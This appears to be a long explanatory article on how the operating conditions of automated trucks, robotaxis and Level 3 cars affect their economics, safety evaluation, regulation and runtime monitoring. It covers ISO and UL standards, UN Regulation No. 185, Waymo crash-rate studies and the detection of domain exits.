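An automated truck should sometimes be compared with two drivers rather than one. Hauliers already get around the limit on driving hours by sending two drivers, who take turns and can together drive for up to 22 hours a day. Compared with such a team, the automated truck saves the cost of two people but doesn't add hours.

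A driverless truck saves the most time on long routes because it doesn't have to stop to rest. The drive between Fort Worth and Phoenix takes 16 hours, but a lone driver also has to rest for 10, so the trip takes at least 26 hours. A truck that can keep going cuts that by well over a third, and Aurora put the potential saving at half. But the truck saves no time if it has to wait 10 hours for a storm to pass in West Texas.

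### Households that keep the car

A robotaxi service that cannot make a few of a passenger's trips can lose all the others too. Templeton argues that a robotaxi company succeeds when households give up a car, at first usually the second of two. People who still own the car have already paid for most of it, so they have good reason to drive it instead of paying for rides. They will not give it up if the service often fails to get them to work.

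In a hypothetical household, the second car costs $5,000 a year to own and $2 per trip to run, so 600 trips a year bring the total to $6,200. If a robotaxi could serve all 600 trips at $9 each, the household would pay $5,400 and save $800 a year by selling the car.

Now suppose the service covers 95 percent of the trips. The 570 rides cost $5,130, so the household can spend up to $1,070 on the other 30, or about $36 each, before it is worse off than with the car. If the alternative for those trips is a bus or a lift from a neighbour, selling the car still makes sense. If it is a missed shift or an expensive taxi in the snow, the household keeps the car. It then compares $9 for a ride with $2 for driving and mostly drives, so the company loses nearly all of the 570 trips it could have served.

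Templeton answers much of this himself. He points out that private cars break down, highways close and transit workers go on strike, and people cope because other ways of travelling still work. A household that goes from two cars to one still has a car for snowy days, although two people may want it at once. He adds that nobody will blame a robotaxi company for stopping service when the snow is deep enough.

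The hard cases lie between a dusting of snow and a blizzard. In the comments below the article, a reader named Richard Hershberger described an emergency doctor who has to reach the hospital in moderate snow and today drives there carefully. Templeton answered that society lets individuals take risks that it does not let companies take. That seems right to me as an account of public attitudes. An operator might therefore keep a robotaxi parked even if it drives as well in snow as the doctor, because the operator would be answerable for a whole fleet.

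### When the whole fleet stops at once

Every vehicle in an automated fleet can become unavailable in the same hour, whereas private cars break down one at a time. Suppose an operator runs ten trips a day for 100 days and cannot automate 50 of the 1,000. If the 50 are spread evenly, a single spare driver can cover them by making one trip every other day. If they all fall on five stormy days, the operator needs ten spare drivers on those days and none on the other 95. The formula gives both cases the same backup cost per trip, but the second is far more expensive in practice.

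Besides weather, Templeton's causes of downtime include faults in the dispatch software and safety defects serious enough for the operator to stop the service. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the company kept its fleet off the road for at least nine months. One nine-month stoppage in ten years removes 7.5 percent of the service's time, more than the 5 percent lost to weather in a service that is otherwise always available.

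Templeton suggests that a robotaxi operator could, as backup, pay for rides with human drivers, hand out transit tickets, or keep people on call to plug a steering wheel into the robotaxis and drive them. The operator could also agree with a competitor to serve each other's customers during an outage. This helps with a software fault, but not with snow, which stops both fleets. Hershberger objected that the competitor would also need an improbable number of spare cars.

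These plans get harder to carry out as automation spreads. Templeton notes that paying for human-driven rides works only if those rides are still available. While robotaxis are a small part of a city's traffic, their passengers can switch to ordinary taxis for a day. If robotaxis have put most taxi drivers out of work, a pause like those during the storms of November 2026 would leave far more people seeking rides from the few drivers who remain.

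### Rain and the demand for rides

Bad weather can also increase the number of people who want a ride. Brodeur and Nield (2018), in *An empirical analysis of taxi, Lyft and Uber rides*, compared rainy and dry hours in New York City. Uber and Lyft each provided roughly 20 percent more rides per hour in the rain, while taxis provided about 5 percent more. These figures count completed rides, so they understate demand if some people wanted a car and could not find one.

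The effect on availability is smaller than one might expect. If a service cannot run in 5 percent of hours, and people request 20 percent more rides in those hours, the share of requests it misses is

(0.05 × 1.2) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 1.2) ≈ 5.9 percent

Even if demand doubled in bad weather, the service would miss only 9.5 percent of requests.

In the hypothetical service with 1,000 trips, missing 5.9 percent of requests instead of 5 percent lowers the net value by about $230. If the rush for rides also doubles the cost of backup to $30 a trip, the operator loses about another $890, so the price of backup matters more than the additional missed requests. Robotaxi companies that rely on ordinary ride-hailing for backup would be buying rides when many other people want them too.

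But severe weather such as a blizzard may affect travel differently from rain in New York. Many people stay at home, and the trips that remain may be more urgent, like the doctor's.

### Mixed fleets and freight that can wait

Hauliers have better options than robotaxi companies when conditions stop the system from driving, because they can keep human drivers for other work and some loads can wait. Hirschbach, a haulier that signed a memorandum of understanding for 500 Aurora trucks, plans to give them the longer and less popular routes. McLane, which supplies restaurants, wants its drivers to concentrate on the last miles to the customer. Aurora quotes executives of both companies supporting this division of work.

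Such a fleet already has drivers, and it may not need extra trucks for them. Aurora's trucks still have controls for a human, and its staff drive them manually on some development runs. On a rainy day, a haulier could in principle assign a driver to a truck that would otherwise have driven itself.

The division of work that makes a mixed fleet attractive also makes it harder for human drivers to take over loads when the automated trucks can't run. A McLane driver who delivers to restaurants during the day is not free to take a load 1,000 miles to Phoenix that evening. Hirschbach's drivers may welcome automation because they no longer want those trips. The proportion of automated trucks matters too. If 10 trucks in a fleet of 100 are automated, a storm leaves 10 loads to spread among 90 drivers. If 50 are automated, each of the 50 drivers would have to take a second load.

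Waiting costs less when the customer can accept a delay. Delivering a pallet of tinned food a day late may cost the haulier almost nothing extra, as in the last row of the table, where even 60 percent availability pays. A dispatcher can assign the loads with the most flexible deadlines to automated trucks and keep drivers for the rest.

Hirschbach, an Aurora customer, hauls loads between Dallas and Laredo that include berries for Driscoll's, which spoil. Transport Topics reported that it was also using the Phoenix route for expedited freight, where customers pay for speed. Urgent loads like these benefit the most from a truck that can run without rest breaks, but they also suffer the most when it has to stop for the weather.

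### The market for Level 3 cars

Level 3 systems in private cars have sold poorly because each automated trip brought the driver only a small benefit. By the reasoning so far, their low availability should do little harm, since the driver is already in the seat and backup costs almost nothing.

In March 2021, Honda became the first carmaker to offer a Level 3 system, which worked in traffic jams, on 100 Legend saloons for lease in Japan. The car was priced at 11 million yen, then about $100,000. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, for €5,000 before tax on an S-Class, and later offered it in California and Nevada for $2,500 a year. In March 2024, BMW introduced a €6,000 option for the 7 Series in Germany that worked at up to 60 km/h.

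Whether $2,500 a year is a good price depends on the driver's commute. Someone who spends 30 minutes of each working day in traffic jams where the system works, 220 days a year, gets 110 hours in which to read or answer messages, which works out at about $23 an hour. At 10 minutes a day, the price rises to about $68 an hour. Drivers who rarely meet a jam on a suitable motorway pay the same annual price for almost no free time.

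Level 3 also competes with driver assistance, which usually costs less and works at higher speeds and on more roads. Driver assistance requires constant supervision but helps for most of the journey, while Level 3 lets the driver stop supervising for a small part of it. To address the speed problem, Mercedes-Benz raised Drive Pilot's limit in Germany to 95 km/h, which let it work in flowing traffic in the right-hand lane.

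In January 2026 Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, its main model, citing modest demand and high production costs, and turned to a Level 2 system for city streets. According to press reports soon afterwards, BMW was also dropping Level 3 from its revised 7 Series. Stellantis had shelved its Level 3 system in August 2025, before any customer could buy it.

General Motors is still pursuing this kind of system. In October 2025 it announced one for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ that would let drivers take their eyes off the road on highways. If it works at normal highway speeds, a driver could use it for hours on a long journey, not only when traffic has almost stopped.

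## How standards and regulators judge safety inside the domain

These calculations all assume that the system drives safely inside its domain. Somebody has to check this before a haulier or a commuter relies on the system, and the domain determines what they need to check.

Nobody can fully test the claim that a truck "drives safely", because the roads and weather in which it might fail are endless. The makers of our example truck can instead claim that it crashes no more often than a careful human driver would on one motorway, at up to 80 km/h in the dry and 60 km/h in light rain, with the road surface at 3°C or above. A tester can look for evidence against this narrower claim.

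Claiming that a system is safe only within its domain is still demanding, since makers who include light rain in the domain cannot blame it for a crash. The UN rules for driver assistance, as published by EUR-Lex, define automated driving systems by their ability to manage "all driving situations reasonably expected" within their domain without further input from the driver.

Road driving alone can hardly prove that an automated vehicle is safe, even within a narrow domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible benchmark. To show with 95 percent confidence that its truck meets this benchmark, a maker would need about 30 million hours without a death (−ln 0.05 ÷ 10⁻⁷). A fleet of 1,500 trucks, each running 20 hours a day,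 would take almost three years to reach that total, and the maker would have changed the software many times by then. Standards and regulators therefore combine road driving with simulation, track tests and structured reasoning about what could go wrong.

### Three standards for developers

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with accidents that happen without any part failing. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers electronic faults. Suppose the spray behind a lorry looks like a solid object to our truck's lidar, and the truck brakes hard with a car close behind. Every part worked as designed, but the system's perception was not good enough for the conditions. Developers who follow ISO 21448 search for the conditions that trigger such behaviour, and can then improve the system or remove those conditions from its domain.

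The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers can test and fix the known hazards, and they can estimate how often unknown ones will turn up using a method from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose our truck's makers log 10,000 trips and meet 12 kinds of hazard exactly once each. The estimated chance of meeting a new kind on the next trip is 12 ÷ 10,000, or 0.12 percent. A fleet making 100 trips a day would then meet a new kind of hazard about every eight days.

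The estimate holds only if future trips resemble past ones. If the makers logged all 10,000 trips in summer, they can infer little from it about November, even about days warm enough to be inside the domain.

ISO 34502, published in 2022, sets out how developers can choose and evaluate test scenarios for motorways and similar roads. It groups difficulties by whether they affect what the system perceives, how surrounding traffic behaves, or how well the vehicle responds to its controls. Within each group, developers vary the details of a situation and look for crashes that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

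For example, a car joins the motorway 20 metres in front of our truck while travelling 10 metres a second slower. If the truck takes half a second to react, it closes 5 metres of the gap and has 15 left. To avoid a crash, it must brake at

10² / (2 × 15) ≈ 3.3 m/s²

If the loaded truck can brake at 5 m/s² on a dry road but only 3 m/s² on a wet one, it avoids the crash only on the dry road. At 60 km/h instead of 80, it would have closed the gap much more slowly, and braking at about 0.6 m/s² would have been enough. Tests like these can therefore justify the makers' lower speed limit for rain.

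Whether a crash counts as preventable depends on which human driver the developer compares the truck with. A driver who took 1.2 seconds to react would have to brake at over 6 m/s², which the truck cannot do even on a dry road. A driver who took 0.8 seconds would need only 4.2 m/s² and could avoid the crash. A developer who assumes the slower driver would call the dry-road crash unpreventable and might not count it against the system.

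UL 4600, a standard from the American organisation UL whose third edition appeared in 2023, concerns the *safety case*. This is an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated domain. The developer makes a broad claim, divides it into smaller ones, and supports each with tests, analysis or operating data. The standard lists many topics that the argument must cover, but it sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular road test.

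The lists include what happens when the vehicle leaves its domain. For ice, our truck's makers would have to argue that the truck detects falling surface temperatures in time, that it can stop safely if ice forms anyway, and that the risk from the remaining cases is acceptable. They would also have to consider unexpected departures, such as a burst water main flooding the road on a dry day.

A safety case can accommodate very different designs more easily than a fixed list of tests can. But weak evidence or poor review makes it unreliable. UL 4600 calls for independent assessment partly because developers who have spent years on a system are poorly placed to find flaws in their own argument.

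### When the UN rules take effect

These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two instruments with largely the same technical content, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, and apply to Level 3 and above. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers in its entry for Regulation No. 185 (*Automated Driving Systems*, 2026), so the regulation would cover our truck.

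Countries that apply Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement, recognise each other's approvals, so a truck approved in one can be sold in the others. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. That agreement does not provide for mutual recognition. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), regulations of this kind are non-binding templates, and each country decides whether and how to adopt them.

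Regulation No. 185 is due to enter into force around 30 January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the text on 30 July 2026, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. That would require 13 of the 62 members, which is unlikely because more than half took part in the June vote and all of those voted in favour. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quoted a UN official who also expected January 2027, while UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date roughly one month after the vote, which is too early for Regulation No. 185.

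The global technical regulation has no comparable waiting period. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, a vote of the forum formally establishes the regulation, and each member is then expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of it. The regulation has therefore existed since 24 June, but that alone does not oblige an American truck maker to do anything.

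| Instrument | Date | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Established 24 June 2026 | None until a country adopts it |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | About 30 January 2027, barring enough objections | Approvals recognised among the countries that apply it |
| Guidance on both | Possible adoption in March 2027 | Helps makers and authorities interpret the rules |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | 1 July 2027 for new vehicle types, 1 July 2028 for all | Mandatory in China for Levels 3 and 4 |

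China published its national standard on the same day as the UN notice, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Its representative had told the UN working group in January that the Chinese rules would build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions. The United States is moving more slowly. In July 2026 NHTSA began collecting comments on an update to its voluntary guidance and plans to accept them for a year.

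Under the current timetable, the first applicants under Regulation No. 185 will also lack official guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the forum may adopt it in March 2027, about two months after the regulation takes effect. Until then, manufacturers and authorities have only drafts to help them agree on what the more general requirements mean.

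### What the UN rules require

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* defines the domain for a *feature* rather than for the whole vehicle, as SAE International does. If our truck had one feature for the motorway and another for parking in the depot, its makers would have to describe two domains and show that each feature was safe within its own domain.

Within the domain, the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and it must pose no unreasonable risk. The rules do not quantify how well such a driver performs. Under a proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the comparison, and no single approach would be presumed better. One manufacturer could use crash statistics and another a computer model of a driver. Even if both used models, one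 might assume a reaction time of 0.8 seconds and the other 1.2, which would give different results for the same merging car. The approval authority therefore has to examine how the comparison was made as closely as its results.

The manufacturer supports its claim with a safety case and an audited *safety management system*, the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the "organizing mechanism" for showing that the manufacturer has identified the hazards, reduced them and tested the system enough for its intended scope. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements and on reports from vehicles in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria.

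How much testing is enough depends on the domain. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes passages that require manufacturers to choose scenarios that give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries" and to state the metrics and targets they used. The scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations and failures. Assessors then consider the results of simulation, track tests and road tests together, so strong evidence from one can make up for a gap in another.

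Foretellix, which sells software for measuring this kind of coverage, writes that "miles driven is not evidence", a stronger claim than the passages it quotes make. Road tests are one of the three types of testing that the rules require, but a manufacturer cannot rely on a large total without showing which parts of the domain the miles came from. If our truck drove a million dry miles and 200 in light rain, the total would be very little evidence of how safely it drives in rain.

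The manufacturer also chooses the coverage target. It could divide rainfall into two bands, from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2.5 millimetres an hour, test once in each, and report 100 percent coverage of rainfall in the domain. If it used ten bands and tested in eight, it would report 80 percent despite testing more, and an authority that compared only the percentages would prefer the weaker evidence from the two tests.

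Authorities can run their own confirmatory tests. A European Commission proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would let them test inside the domain, at its boundary or outside it, including by simulation. For our truck, an assessor might lower the road temperature from 4°C to 2°C during a simulated trip. A manufacturer that had tested only on warm roads would have no evidence of how the truck responds to that change.

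British officials found that some requirements in the text lack a provision for assessing them and that some assessment provisions match no requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). An authority might therefore have no agreed way to check whether a truck meets a requirement. A second phase of work, which covers how to describe domains among many other topics, begins with a meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026. Its draft amendments are due by January 2029.

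After approval, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. The vehicles must also record safety data. Authorities can thereby learn about hazards that the tests missed, including the unknown hazards that ISO 21448 covers.

Because serious crashes are rare, regulators would also like to learn from near misses. Research presented by the European Commission in October 2026 tested whether simple measurements could tell crashes from normal driving, using driving records that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking by this distance would rate a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 percent of the time. *Time-to-collision*, the time until two vehicles would meet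 if neither changed speed or course, scored 0.832.

These scores are good enough to flag trips for review, but probably not to estimate a truck's crash rate. Crashes are so rare that even an accurate warning sign produces mostly false alarms. An automated truck might also keep shorter distances safely because it reacts faster, or keep long distances and crash for another reason.

### Approval of a vehicle and permission for a domain

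The European Union has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They cover vehicles that operate in a predefined area, vehicles that travel between fixed hubs, and automated parking. Our truck, which runs between two depots, would belong to the second group. Until recently, manufacturers in all three groups depended on an exemption that let them register up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The limit reduces how many people a mistake can harm, but it doesn't make an individual truck safer.

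The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since 24 March, begins to lift that limit, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car finds a space and later returns to its user. It also adds technical requirements for these systems, which may not exceed 30 km/h.

Within this small, slow domain, the Commission can set a much stricter standard than "no unreasonable risk". The car must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. At 30 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 6 metres to stop once the brakes engage. Our truck, braking at 5 m/s² from 80 km/h, needs 49 metres. A regulator could not sensibly require the truck to avoid every collision, because a car can always swerve into those 49 metres.

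The amendment also lists physical tests. Testers place an object in up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve on a ramp or within a metre of where a downward slope begins, and the car must stop before reaching it. Manufacturers select the scenarios that suit their car parks, but the approval authority can require more scenarios and sets the pass and fail criteria.

The manufacturer specifies the size of that object, which represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A system that fails to detect a crawling toddler could pass if the manufacturer specified an older child and the authority accepted this. The authority therefore has to consider who uses the car park, as well as whether the car stopped.

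California ties its permits more directly to the domain. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles authorises each company to operate under stated conditions, which can differ between companies on the same streets. In September 2021 it allowed Cruise to run commercial robotaxis in parts of San Francisco from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. at up to 30 miles per hour. Waymo's permit, issued the same day, covered parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties at up to 65 miles per hour and was not limited to night. Both permits allowed driving in rain and light fog.

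The department used the same approach for private cars. Its June 2023 permit for Drive Pilot covered certain highways in daylight at up to 40 miles per hour. It excluded city streets, construction zones, flooded roads, and heavy rain or fog. Applicants had to disclose the domain and certify that their vehicles could not drive themselves outside it, so they had to return to the department to add a new area or type of weather.

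A police officer can check whether a robotaxi was out at noon or going too fast, but "light fog", like any weather limit without a number, is hard to check. The approach also depends heavily on what companies certify about their own vehicles. Its main advantage is that the department can start with a small domain and enlarge it as evidence accumulates, whereas type approval is better suited to selling the same vehicle in many places.

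### Adding snow to Waymo's domain

When Waymo set out its plan for winter weather in October 2025, it said its cars could already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but it was still validating them for snow. Its four-step method shows how much work it can take to add one condition to a domain.

The first step is to define the condition. Snow can be a light dusting or a whiteout, and the road beneath may be ploughed, slushy or icy. Snow piled along the roadside still changes the street after the sky clears. Waymo gathered examples by driving tens of thousands of miles in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula.

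Waymo's sixth-generation hardware has heating elements and automatic cleaning to keep its sensors clear. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and it changes the car's speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Each car also shares data on road conditions with others in the same city, so a robotaxi that detects ice on a bridge could make the next one slow down before it gets there.

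The third step is validation on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. Simulation lets engineers continue winter testing through the summer and test rare events, such as the once-in-a-century snow that fell on New Orleans in early 2025. Finally, the company opens the service with guidelines on when cars may run, based on local conditions. Waymo could then let its cars drive in a dusting of snow in Denver but keep them parked in a blizzard.

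The road miles alone could not have validated the system. If Waymo had driven 50,000 miles in snow without a crash, it could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the crash rate was below about one per 17,000 miles. At that rate, a person who drives 13,000 miles a year would crash about every 15 months. Most of the case for the system's safety in snow therefore has to come from track tests, simulation, and evidence that the simulated snow behaves like real snow.

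Waymo's description of the process is useful, but it gives no pass mark for any step and no snowfall rate or level of grip at which the cars would stop running.

### Crash rates from favourable conditions

Once a service is running, its crash record is the most direct evidence of its safety. But people often compare that record with an average for all human driving, which includes conditions the system avoids.

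Suppose human drivers in a region do 90 percent of their driving in good conditions and 10 percent in bad ones. An automated system drives only in the good conditions.

| Conditions | Share of human miles | Human crashes per million miles | System crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Bad | 10% | 10.0 | Does not drive |
| Overall | 100% | 2.8 | 2.4 |

In the only conditions where the system drives, it crashes 20 percent more often than human drivers, so using it in their place makes the roads slightly more dangerous. Its operator could still advertise it as safer than human drivers, because its crash rate is 14 percent lower than the human average across all conditions, which is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8.

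Comparing robotaxis with the average human crash rate for a whole county can also make them look worse than they are, because they spend much of their time on crowded city streets, where human drivers crash more often per mile than elsewhere. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024), by Chen, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, adjusted the human crash rates in three counties to reflect where the company's cars drove. This raised the human rate in San Francisco by between 10 and 47 percent, depending on how severe the crashes were. In Los Angeles the change ranged from a 7 percent decrease to a 34 percent increase.

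In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), also at Waymo, compared the company's cars with human-driven cars on surface streets in the same areas. "Rider-only" means no human driver was in the car. They took Waymo's crashes up to January 2025 from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95 percent confidence interval: 87 to 99 percent) and 92 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. They had 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, although that figure rests on a small number of events.

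In its public safety data, the company has since extended the comparison to 127 million miles, up to September 2025, and reports 91 percent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries.

Matching by location still doesn't account for weather. If Waymo parks its cars during a storm, crashes during the storm count only in the human figures. Suppose 5 percent of the human miles were in weather that Waymo avoids, and the crash rate on those miles was three times the rate on the rest. The overall human crash rate would be 10 percent too high for a fair comparison (0.95 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.10), and an 85 percent reduction would shrink to 83.5 percent.

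Bad weather could explain the entire reduction only if bad-weather miles were about 114 times as dangerous as the others. That is not credible, so Waymo's cars are very probably safer than the human drivers around them on the streets and in the weather where they run. But the same bias would erase a 5 percent advantage, so a company with a narrower domain or a weaker record should not be presumed safer than human drivers.

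Another gap is that Chen and colleagues could adjust for time of day only in San Francisco, where the adjustment changed the human rates by between −2 and +16 percent. The human group also includes drunk, tired and very inexperienced drivers, so it is the right comparison for estimating the effect of replacing ordinary traffic with robotaxis, but a lower standard than the UN's competent and careful driver.

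Companies also have to report robotaxi crashes that a human driver might never mention to the police, so the researchers raised the human injury rate, assuming that about a third of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported. Without this correction, an 80 percent reduction would be about 71 percent. The correction affects the size of the reduction much more than the weather does, but there is still a reduction without it.

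Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with a human benchmark. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims. The benchmark matches human drivers by where they keep their cars, which is cruder than matching them by where they drive. The comparison also counts only crashes that led to a claim against the driver's side, so it measures fault better than it measures how often a passenger is in a crash.

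Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. The recent US road death rate is about 1.3 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have fewer than two deaths, on average, in 127 million miles. That estimate is rough because the national rate combines motorways, country lanes and city streets in all weather.

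## How a vehicle recognises that it is leaving its domain

This evidence covers only driving inside the domain. A vehicle that nobody supervises has to detect for itself when conditions move outside it. Under SAE International's definitions, Level 3 and Level 4 systems must do this, but ISO 34503 describes how to write the limits down and sets no requirements for monitoring them. Developers therefore design the monitoring themselves, and regulators have to judge whether it is good enough.

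### From a measurement to a decision

A monitor repeatedly measures an attribute such as rain, compares the result with the domain's limit and estimates how soon the vehicle will reach that limit. After each check, the system continues, slows down, changes its route or starts the fallback.

Position is the easiest attribute to measure. The truck in our example can locate itself by combining satellite positioning with landmarks on its map, and the end of the permitted motorway is known from the start of the trip.

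Rain is harder because the truck's rainfall limits use a one-minute average. If a shower of 12 millimetres an hour starts suddenly, the average takes 12.5 seconds to pass 2.5 millimetres an hour and 50 seconds to pass 10. At 60 km/h, the truck covers more than 800 metres in those 50 seconds. A shorter average would react faster, but it would also react to the spray from a passing lorry.

The truck can estimate visibility from the distance at which its cameras first detect mapped road signs. If a sign that normally appears at 400 metres appears at 250, there is probably fog. On a stretch without signs, the truck needs another method.

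Grip is the most difficult condition to detect, because it can be measured from the tyres only when the truck brakes, accelerates or steers hard enough for them to slip. The makers therefore chose surface temperature as a stand-in. But a bridge can freeze while the road on either side is still warm enough to drive on, and a thermometer that reads the road 5 metres ahead gives less than a quarter of a second's warning at 80 km/h. The truck therefore also needs forecasts, or reports from vehicles that have already crossed the bridge.

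The monitor also has to check the truck's own sensors, because a dirty or broken one reduces what the truck can handle even if the weather stays the same. The system can respond by narrowing its limits during the trip, which a 2018 conference paper cited in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) calls "runtime restriction of the operational design domain". For example, if the heater on the truck's lidar fails, the system could lower its rain limit to zero and continue as long as the road is dry.

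Suppose fog has cut visibility to 500 metres, and it is falling by 20 metres a minute. The truck's limit is 300 metres, so it has about 10 minutes left, enough for 13 kilometres at 80 km/h. It can reach a rest area 8 kilometres away with four minutes to spare. If visibility falls by 40 metres a minute, the truck has only 5 minutes, or less than 7 kilometres, and needs a closer place to stop. Slowing down makes a crash less likely, but the truck then covers less ground before visibility reaches the limit.

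These predictions are rough because fog doesn't thicken at a steady rate. A cautious system would plan for the fastest plausible rate and keep a stopping place within reach.

Researchers increasingly treat the domain as something the vehicle uses while driving, as well as a description for engineers and regulators. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) traces this change through several studies. Jiang and colleagues (2024) linked domain monitoring to reduced driving modes, so that a vehicle near a limit can do less without stopping. Lee and colleagues (2024) found that when the vehicle makes its final manoeuvre and how it stops affect safety after a fault. Aniculăesei and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a controlled reduction in functions, with decisions and control passing elsewhere when the automation reached its limits.

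Together, these studies support a graded response rather than a simple switch between "working" and "not working". *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* adds that engineers rarely use the choice of fallback to decide what hardware a vehicle needs. Yet a truck that must drive another 8 kilometres after its main lidar fails needs a much better backup than one that can pull onto the shoulder within seconds.

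### How much warning the vehicle gets

| Kind of exit | Example for the truck | Warning | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | The permitted motorway ends | Before departure | Plan the trip to end at a depot |
| Gradual | Fog thickens | Minutes | Slow down, leave at a junction or stop at a rest area |
| Sudden | Cones close a lane that the map shows as open | Seconds | Brake or move to an open lane |

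A truck that detects unmapped cones 150 metres ahead at 80 km/h has less than seven seconds before it reaches them. With half a second to react and braking at 5 m/s², it needs about 60 metres to stop. That leaves 90 metres, or four seconds, to establish that the cones close its lane and choose what to do. If it first recognises them at 50 metres, it cannot stop in time.

How suddenly a vehicle leaves its domain depends partly on what information it has. A road authority may plan a closure weeks ahead, and if the details reach the dispatcher, the truck can take another route or stay in the depot. Otherwise, the truck meets the closure without warning. With better data, operators can therefore know about some of these exits before departure, but not those caused by a crash or a burst water main.

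### Missed exits and false alarms

A monitor can miss a real exit or raise an alarm when the vehicle is still inside its domain. Changing the threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

Suppose our truck makes 1,000 winter trips and encounters ice on 20 of them. Its makers compare two settings for the surface temperature at which it stops. All the figures are invented.

| Truck stops below | Icy trips caught | Icy trips missed | False alarms | Trips without a stop |
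|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 15 | 5 | 20 | 965 |
| 3°C | 19 | 1 | 98 | 883 |

The monitor can still be useful even though 98 of its 117 alarms at 3°C are false. It raises a false alarm on only 10 percent of the trips without ice. Most alarms are false because ice is rare, as with the warning signs for crashes.

The stricter setting prevents four trips on undetected ice, but it lowers the share of trips that finish without a stop from 96.5 to 88.3 percent. If a stop costs $500, the 82 additional stops cost $41,000, or about $10,000 for each icy trip caught. If one in 100 undetected icy trips leads to a crash that costs $2 million, catching one saves $20,000 on average, which is more than it costs. If only one in 1,000 does, catching one saves $2,000, and the operator loses money. A regulator might still require the stricter setting, since other people on the road bear much of the risk.

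The calculation also leaves out any crashes caused by unnecessary stops, so an extremely sensitive monitor may be less safe than a moderately sensitive one.

Better measurements can reduce both missed exits and false alarms, but adding a second sensor does not always do so. A truck might have a thermometer and a wheel-slip detector that each miss 5 percent of icy trips and raise false alarms on 10 percent of other trips, with independent errors. If the truck stops when either sensor raises an alarm, it misses only 0.25 percent of icy trips but stops unnecessarily on 19 percent of the others. If it stops only when both raise an alarm, unnecessary stops fall to 1 percent, but it misses almost 10 percent of icy trips. Real errors are rarely independent, and a second sensor helps less if the same wet snow can disable both.

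### Where written limits and learned models differ

Even a perfect monitor of rain, fog and temperature would not detect every situation in which the truck drives badly. Automated vehicles recognise much of their surroundings with machine-learning models trained on examples, and these models can fail for reasons that nobody would think to include in the domain's definition. For example, low winter sun reflecting off a wet road might hide a row of cones from the truck's cameras while every measured condition is within its limit.

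*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns aircraft that use cameras to land, describes a mismatch between the boundaries that different monitors check. Some monitors compare the state of the vehicle and its environment with the written requirements. Others check whether the incoming data fall within the ranges and distributions the model depends on. A vehicle can be inside one boundary and outside the other.

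According to the paper, engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. If they could write down what every lane closure looks like, they would have less need for a model that learns from examples. A complete written definition of the domain would require the knowledge they lacked when they built the model.

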